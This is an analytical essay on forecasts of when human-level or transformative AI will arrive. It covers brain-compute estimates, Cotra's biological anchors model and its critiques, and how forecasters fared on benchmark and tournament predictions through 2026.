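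| Operations per second | Source of the estimate | Date drawn from it | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2020s | 2023 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | None | 2027 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, function of each region | 2023 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, top of main range | None | 2033 | 2047 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, every connection in detail | About 2031 on his curve | 2040 | 2060 |

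Moravec counted instructions, Kurzweil counted calculations, and Carlsmith counted FLOP. These units differ slightly, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs.

Kurzweil's answer to Rothstein holds only if the price of computing falls as fast as he assumed. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, an error of a factor of a billion would shift his forecast by sixty years instead of twenty-six.

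### Legg's forecasts

At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, charted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and extended the trend to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030 (Legg 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*). He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and that faster computers would help by letting them search more widely and settle for less efficient algorithms.

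Legg's most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" was 2025, his mean was 2028, and he gave a 90% probability to the range from 2018 to 2036. Growth in computing made these dates possible but didn't determine them. Legg judged that neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have models that could stand in for the cortex, which he considered the hardest part.

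In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman objected to the narrow range. He argued that if people with similar knowledge disagreed, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Shulman named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave estimates close to his own, but conceded that he had probably selected them.

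Shane Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME that he first made this prediction more than two decades ago. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he more recently gave the same odds and year for what he calls "minimal AGI".

Legg's forecasts give similar years but may refer to different levels of AI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years later. In 2009 he wrote only "roughly human level", which could mean either. If he meant minimal AGI, his forecast has held steady. If he meant full AGI, his central date has slipped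 from 2028 into the early 2030s, which is still inside his original range.

### Grading the forecasts

The forecasts of hardware growth were good but slightly too high. In 2020 Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a little under half of what Legg had predicted eleven years earlier. The yearly doubling of the late 1990s did not last. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* put the speed of the fastest machine in December 1997 at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Between that machine and Fugaku, the top speed doubled 18 times in about 22 and a half years, or once every 15 months. If it had doubled every year, the fastest machine in 2020 would have been more than twenty times faster than Fugaku.

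Kurzweil's curve was further off. Around the publication of his 2024 book, he said that a dollar bought half a trillion calculations per second, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. His formula had predicted that level for about 2019 and twenty times as much for 2023. On Science Friday he gave a lower figure, 135 billion, and said he had thought human ability would require about a trillion. If the trillion is also per dollar, it equals 10¹⁵ for $1,000, a tenth of his 2005 threshold. He did not change his forecast date of 2029.

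Whether hardware equal to the brain has arrived depends on whose estimate of the brain one uses. It has arrived by Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough by about 2008, and according to Legg, by the end of 2009 a machine 200 times faster than Moravec's threshold was due in little more than a year. On either of Kurzweil's recent figures, $1,000 now buys more than 10¹⁴ calculations per second, well before Moravec's deadline of 2030, but it doesn't yet buy the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil estimated for the brain. More expensive computers had already reached the estimates that Carlsmith found most plausible by 2020.

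The assumption that capable software would soon follow the hardware has the weakest record. Supercomputers passed Moravec's threshold more than fifteen years ago, but Legg still considers even minimal AGI to be in the future. The delay is only a few years if measured from when a $1,000 machine passed the threshold. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Moravec's of 2050 have not yet failed. The year Legg considered most likely has passed, but his range extends to 2036.

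Still, these forecasters were right that AI's abilities were linked to computing power, which many of their contemporaries doubted. In an undated early interview, Fandom's *Scenario*, Legg expected a boom in AI around 2020 and then a decade of rapid progress, and the boom came at about that time. But the link did not depend on computing power reaching a fixed threshold set by the speed of the brain.

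### Running a mind and training one

A computer as fast as the brain can run a program as capable as the brain, if someone has the program. In modern AI the program comes from training, which takes far more computation than running the trained program. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A computer just fast enough to classify one image a second would need about 32 years to train the network. Training also requires data or practice. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played almost five million games against itself to train.

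Moravec had partly foreseen this. He imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would process large training sets and copy the results into huge numbers of robots. But he based his forecast date on the price of the robot's computer. He doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to produce a single artificial human. The factories he imagined, however, could copy the result without limit, and a developer who can sell millions of copies has good reason to spend that much on training long before a computer as powerful as a brain costs $1,000.

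Training raises the amount of computation required, which pushes the date back, but it also raises the amount a developer will pay, which brings the date forward. It also lets forecasters quantify the difficulty of software, because training turns computation and data into programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates of the brain's computing power as one input to a forecast of when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system.

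## Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra posted her forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines*, on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. She warned that it might contain errors and did not represent the institutional view of her employer, Open Philanthropy. She forecast the arrival of a "transformative model", a single system whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster than it does today.

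Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, using the brain and its history as anchors. She then forecast how much training developers could afford in each later year.

### Six estimates of the training requirement

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into producing a human brain. The answer depends on what counts as the brain's training. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists her six candidates and the weight she gave each.

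The lifetime anchor counts the computation that a brain performs from birth to age 32, or about 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because artifacts tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Even with this adjustment, she gave the anchor little weight because it implied a substantial chance that transformative AI would take no more computation to train than AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

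At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm.

The three neural-network anchors use only the brain's speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about as many FLOP as the brain in each "subjective second", the time in which the model handles as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words. The requirement is then

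training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of training

The second factor depends on how many examples the model needs and how long each one lasts. Larger models need more examples, and Cotra used existing neural networks to estimate how many. She calls the length of an example the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in her report, so she used separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons.

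The genome anchor combines the brain's speed with far fewer parameters, about 750 million, which is the number of bytes in the human genome. It also assumes that each example lasts years, because evolution gets feedback from whole lives.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain speed, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
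| Genome | Brain speed, one parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain speed, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain speed, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six figures are far too low. Added from the top of the table, the weights pass 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of her distribution is around 10³⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less.

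### What developers could afford

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based the limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold improvement.
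- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The total gain had a limit that depended on the anchor, from a factor of 100 for the lifetime anchor to 100,000 for evolution.

After 2025, these rates together increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every two and a half years. For each year, Cotra calculated how much of her distribution of requirements a developer could afford to meet. This gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

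Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when obstacles such as regulation could delay it. She also thought it understated the chance later in the century, because by then researchers would probably have found routes that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so mainly because she lowered the threshold for what a model would need to do. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could quickly develop the remaining abilities. She also thought a model could learn programming from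 short examples, which shifted weight towards the anchors that require less training compute.

She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, that correction alone equals about two and a half years of growth. However, Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows more slowly than its number of parameters, and DeepMind's work on the language model Chinchilla suggested that the two should grow in proportion. A model the size of the brain would then need more training than she had allowed for, which would make the forecast later.

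Cotra's 2020 model treated growth in computation and algorithms as something that happens to AI from outside. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy let AI contribute to its own progress. The basic equation stayed the same:

effective compute of the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In Davidson's model, AI takes over a growing share of the work in software research, chip design and the wider economy. Software and hardware therefore improve faster, and economic growth leaves more money for the next training run. He estimated that AGI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his best-guess scenario, crossing that gap took about twelve years with human investment alone and about five with help from AI.

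Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements, but his median for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 from her framework. Help from AI explained only part of the difference, because he also allowed developers to spend more on the largest training run and considered that having a lot of computation to run AI systems might compensate for weaker systems. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI's GATE model later also combined a threshold from biological anchors with research that AI gradually automates.

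### How fast effective compute grew

By 2026 most active forecasters expected AGI well before 2050. Scott Alexander looked for the reason in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He concluded that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 3.6-fold, based on a comparison John Crox had made a year earlier with Epoch AI data. Their estimates for spending and hardware prices were close, though they left out the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI estimated at threefold.

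Small differences in a yearly rate matter a lot over a gap this wide. The table shows how long it takes to gain twelve orders of magnitude at different rates. The assumed 2.8-fold growth in physical computation is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

| Physical computation, yearly growth | Algorithmic progress, yearly | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (assumed) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 22 |
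| 3.6-fold (measured) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 18 |
| 2.8-fold (assumed) | 3-fold (measured) | 13 |
| 3.6-fold (measured) | 3-fold (measured) | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the gap would close in 2042 at the assumed rates and in 2032 at the measured rates. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by nine of those ten years. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the same gap would take 30 years to close. At a steady 10.7-fold a year, even the evolution anchor would be within reach by 2037.

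Faster growth is only part of the explanation. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, gives a somewhat different comparison, with measured growth of about twelvefold against 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. Putting the new growth rates into that model moved its date for AI able to automate the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also had to cut the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Alexander's summary, in which Epoch AI's growth figures bring the date to 2030, leaves out the lower threshold.

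Crox derived the lower threshold from what AI could already do. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 represented about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to 2022 algorithms, and could automate perhaps 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then estimated how much more effective compute was needed using Davidson's assumption that six orders of magnitude separate automating 1% of tasks from automating all of them. He conceded that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. Lowering the threshold moved the date to 2032 even without faster growth, so this uncertain percentage affects his result at least as much as the measured trends do.

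His new threshold is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor and to the 10³² FLOP at the centre of Epoch AI's 2023 framework. Cotra started from the brain, whereas Epoch AI asked how much training a model would need before an expert judge could no longer readily tell its scientific writing from a human scientist's. When Epoch AI combined a threshold of this kind with faster growth in spending and algorithms, the median was 2029. The calculation had almost the same structure as Cotra's, so the difference of more than twenty years came from the inputs.

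AI progress has also tested the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, Crox's figure for late 2024 is equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, the median of that anchor. The systems of that time were not transformative, so Cotra was right to give the anchor a weight of only 5%.

Estimates of how fast physical computation is growing vary with the models and years included. Longterm Wiki cites Epoch AI figures of 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024 and about fivefold a year since 2020, both higher than the 3.6-fold in Alexander's comparison. If physical computation grew fivefold a year and algorithmic progress contributed another threefold a year, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude would take about ten years.

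The algorithmic figure is less certain because researchers have to infer it from the performance of different models. Crox points out that Epoch AI had few data points, combined results from different tests, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Some efficiency tricks work on one family of models but not the next, which would make the threefold figure too high. Others, like the Transformer, help more at larger scale, which may make it too low.

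Neither rate will necessarily last. Crox expected physical computation to keep its pace only until about 2030, when the data centres for training and running the best models would cost nearly $1 trillion. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training computation to slow. Growth in the supply of chips showed no sign of slowing in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of that year. Developers also use such chips to serve customers and run experiments, so shipments are only a rough guide to the size of the largest training run.

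### The study behind the algorithm forecast

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 OpenAI study of image recognition, which Davidson also used. In it, Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match the score that the network AlexNet reached in 2012. They found that the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, which is equivalent to halving every 16 months, or to efficiency improving about 1.7-fold a year.

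Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that this estimate was weak. She had spent less time on it than on any other main input, and she expected many readers to want a different number.

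Her adjustment made the forecast about four years later, because the twelve orders of magnitude in the table take 22 years at her rate and would take 18 at the study's own. The difference between the study's 1.7-fold and the measured threefold added another five years.

Alexander thinks the rate was slow because AlexNet's score had become an easy target. Researchers had already found most of the savings available there, while much larger savings remained at the frontier. He notes that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The study's use of images probably matters less, since Epoch AI's 2023 model used a rate of about 2.5-fold a year from a later study that also covered computer vision.

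Some evidence for a faster rate was available early. Readers of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that her halving time was much longer than the study's 16 months, and that the study had found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems. One reader relayed Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla's view that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Davidson's 2023 report also described it as doubling about once a year, although according to Crox its model started from about 30%.

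### Can biology set the threshold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue that begins with Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI around 2010. He argued that AI systems do not use computation as brains or evolution do, so knowing how much biology needed helps very little in predicting when engineers will succeed. He also expected researchers to discover methods that need less computation long before anyone could afford the amounts Cotra estimated, so he thought 2050 was too late.

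Yudkowsky objected to treating better algorithms as a multiplier on computation. *Bio Anchors*, an archived version of Alexander's 2022 review, quotes his argument. If methods had become 50 times more efficient since the years before deep learning, then someone with the old methods and 50 times as much computation should have been able to reproduce the AI of 2021, which Yudkowsky thought plainly false. Alexander found this objection one of the most persuasive, and he read Cotra's model as covering ordinary improvements in algorithms but not changes of paradigm.

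In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the model while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard. He argued that training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so if developers could afford it by a certain date, a cheaper route could only make transformative AI arrive sooner. This answers the charge that biology cannot give an exact threshold, but it strengthens Yudkowsky's other point, because a date that serves as an upper bound is too late to be a best guess, and Cotra had presented 2050 as her median.

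Alexander judged in February 2026 that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared, and that AI had improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. The largest break from this pattern he found came in 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computation to work through a problem before answering. He doubted it was big enough to explain Cotra's error. A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, treats this change as exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because models could now improve without the usual increase in training. One commenter there objected that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace training.

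Yudkowsky was right that the 2050 forecast was too late, and he said so when many people thought it was too early. The reason he stressed most, a new paradigm, is still disputed. The growth figures support a simpler explanation, that the existing paradigm advanced about three times as fast each year as Cotra had assumed.

The LessWrong reply also objects to averaging the anchors. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually within a factor of five. But averaging doesn't help if a guess is irrelevant to the question, as the reply argues the computation of ancient nematodes is. Alexander defends the averaging by arguing that the extreme anchors offset each other. He is right that they do, since the middle of the whole distribution is only about three times the medium-horizon figure, a difference of little more than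 a year at Cotra's growth rates. This shows only that including the nematodes changed the result little, and the medium-horizon figure still needs its own justification.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms. She started from the brain's computation and estimated that artificial systems were about two and a half orders of magnitude less efficient, give or take one, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they hardly reflect the state of algorithms in 2020.

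The choice of base year has a large effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, those of 2020 were nine and a half orders of magnitude better than those of 2000, so an estimate that fits one of those years cannot fit the other. Cotra's anchors may be near a sensible threshold, but this part of the method gave her no way to know. Alexander wondered whether everyone had overlooked this problem for six years.

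### Moore's law and fixed growth rates

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper computer chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford enough of it to reach any threshold, even the amount needed to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that the assumption alone doesn't give a date, and that the model is useful because it calculates one.

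Chips have since improved at about the rate Cotra expected, or a little faster. Crox cites gains of 35% to 60% a year in computation per dollar, while Cotra's halving time implies 32%. But spending on training grew about 2.5-fold a year, so most of the growth in physical computation came from larger budgets. Moore's law therefore mattered less to the outcome than nostalgebraist thought. In hindsight, he made a better criticism when he briefly added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs.

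Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster algorithmic progress, with two more years of data. His main objection was that the model was overconfident. Cotra gave the training requirement a very wide distribution but entered the halving times for hardware prices and algorithms as single numbers. If she had instead given even odds to algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold and threefold a year, the wait for twelve orders of magnitude would have been either 22 years or 13, and her forecast would have put much more probability on the early 2030s.

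An interactive version of Cotra's model let readers change the inputs, but her published probabilities did not include the uncertainty they could explore there. Those probabilities gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as the typical median forecast made in early 2026. Alexander thinks a formal test of each input would have shown how much the forecast depended on the rate of algorithmic progress.

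People who changed the inputs reached very different dates. Kokotajlo has recalled that he adjusted each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he believed and got a median of about 2030. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a median of about 2090, using inputs from a tournament of experienced forecasters. Yudkowsky took results like Kokotajlo's as a sign that forecasters choose the inputs to fit a date they already have in mind. Kokotajlo answered that, in his case, working through the model had changed his expectations.

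## Benchmark scores and forecasting tournaments

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models with each other and with people. It measures what an AI system can do, whereas forecasts based on computation start from what goes into the system. To forecast a milestone, a forecaster picks a benchmark that AI should pass only when the milestone is near, then extends the trend in the best score to a threshold, usually the score of human experts.

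RE-Bench shows how hard it is to choose that threshold. METR built it to track the automation of AI research. It has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, though the later figure covers only five of the problems. AI had passed the median expert on a test of AI research, but AI companies still needed their researchers. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that if a company replaced all its technical staff with AI, technical progress would more or less stop.

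### Why a single test wears out

MMLU was for years the standard test of language models. It has multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law, and random guessing scores 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the scores of successive OpenAI models: 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. Scores rose by about 42 points in the first three years and about 4 in the next two. This overstates how much AI progress slowed, because the test had saturated, meaning that the best models were too close to its ceiling for their scores to distinguish them.

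A test is equally uninformative when nearly every model fails it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. Those scores showed no trend from which a forecaster could have predicted the rise that followed. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

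Researchers replace saturated tests with harder ones. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped create Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on that exam rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. But as Lee points out, there is no obvious way to say how much harder Humanity's Last Exam is than MMLU, so each replacement interrupts the record that a forecaster wants to extend.

### Steinhardt's contest

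In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was remarkably high.

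The best score in June 2022 was already 50.3%. On MMLU it was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability. The forecasters did better on the other two tests. They slightly underestimated video recognition (75.3%, against a forecast of 73.0%) and overestimated how well image classifiers would withstand pictures altered to fool them (66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%).

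Nearly all of the surprise on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Google published the result on the last day that counted for the forecasts. If it had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have been too high.

Part of the error may have come from low prizes and a clumsy interface that limited how wide a range participants could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores with no such limits. The June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

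Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated would come from combining two already published methods. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

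Steinhardt had listed the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that when developers make models larger, they also train them on more data.

Scores also depended on the rules of the test. Steinhardt barred calculators because a model with one can try a thousand candidate answers instead of solving the problem. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% in August 2023, but that score did not count under this rule. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) closed on 1 January 2025 with a best score of 94.8%. The 2021 forecasters had predicted 52% for a date six months later.

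### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament comparing 80 superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record of prediction, with 89 experts on existential risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants made forecasts, argued over them in teams and then revised them. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

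By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI. QuALITY, in the third row, tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
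| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. All four failures came from language models improving faster than expected, so they are not independent. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, and Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to anticipate Minerva. He suggested that the experts may simply have known about Minerva, which could explain part of their lead.

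The same participants were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution about new technology therefore does not explain their AI forecasts. Across all graded questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

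The superforecasters' largest errors concerned the cost of training. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in 2022, the year of the forecast. The superforecasters also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024, which would take the largest run to $70 million in about 2033. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, many participants started from what they thought were current costs and applied a modest multiplier.

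Participants expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already about six times higher. The comparison is a little unfair because the question was about retail prices, and large companies pay less. But some participants had used outdated data and unknowingly predicted that computing would become more expensive. The participants' forecasts of algorithmic progress were closer. They expected the computation needed for a given score in image recognition to halve every 1.6 years. That is faster than Cotra had assumed for a transformative model, but about half as fast as Epoch AI's estimate of the historical rate.

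The tournament is less useful for deciding whom to believe about transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the graded questions and beliefs about the risks of the coming century. Some long-range answers were also incoherent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, even though any such year before the first deadline would also count toward the second.

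Superforecasters no longer trail the experts in this way. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts.

### The AI Digest surveys

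AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most were its own followers, and many were early in careers related to AI. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's forecasts with the results. Where the table gives two starting values, the higher is the score OpenAI announced for its o3 model while the survey was open.

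| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
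| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect largely because of when people answered. Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the score was announced. About two-thirds of those on the final leaderboard answered after the announcement. If the survey had closed a month earlier, its FrontierMath forecast would have been at least 16 points too low.

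Old data contributed to some of the other errors. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The starting figure for revenue also relied on a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The outdated number explains only a little of the error in the revenue forecasts. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting point.

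Cotra finished third in the survey. She later judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. People usually expect AI forecasters to make the opposite errors.

Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner, which is a reason not to infer that a group's timelines are right from the accuracy of its benchmark forecasts. The launch post for the next survey, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, mentions this inference, remarking that accurate forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for that year. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines because they think the benchmarks measure only a small part of what human workers do. Epoch AI gives the example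 of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about what high scores mean.

The 2026 survey closed on 25 January and added questions about uplift. Its questions resolve at the end of the year, but progress has already been faster than some forecasts made that same month. Cotra's median forecast for the longest METR time horizon by December was 24 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says this looked clearly too low by early March. Cotra also predicted that AI would probably not be able to write a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of 2026. By August, she had first concluded that this forecast had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

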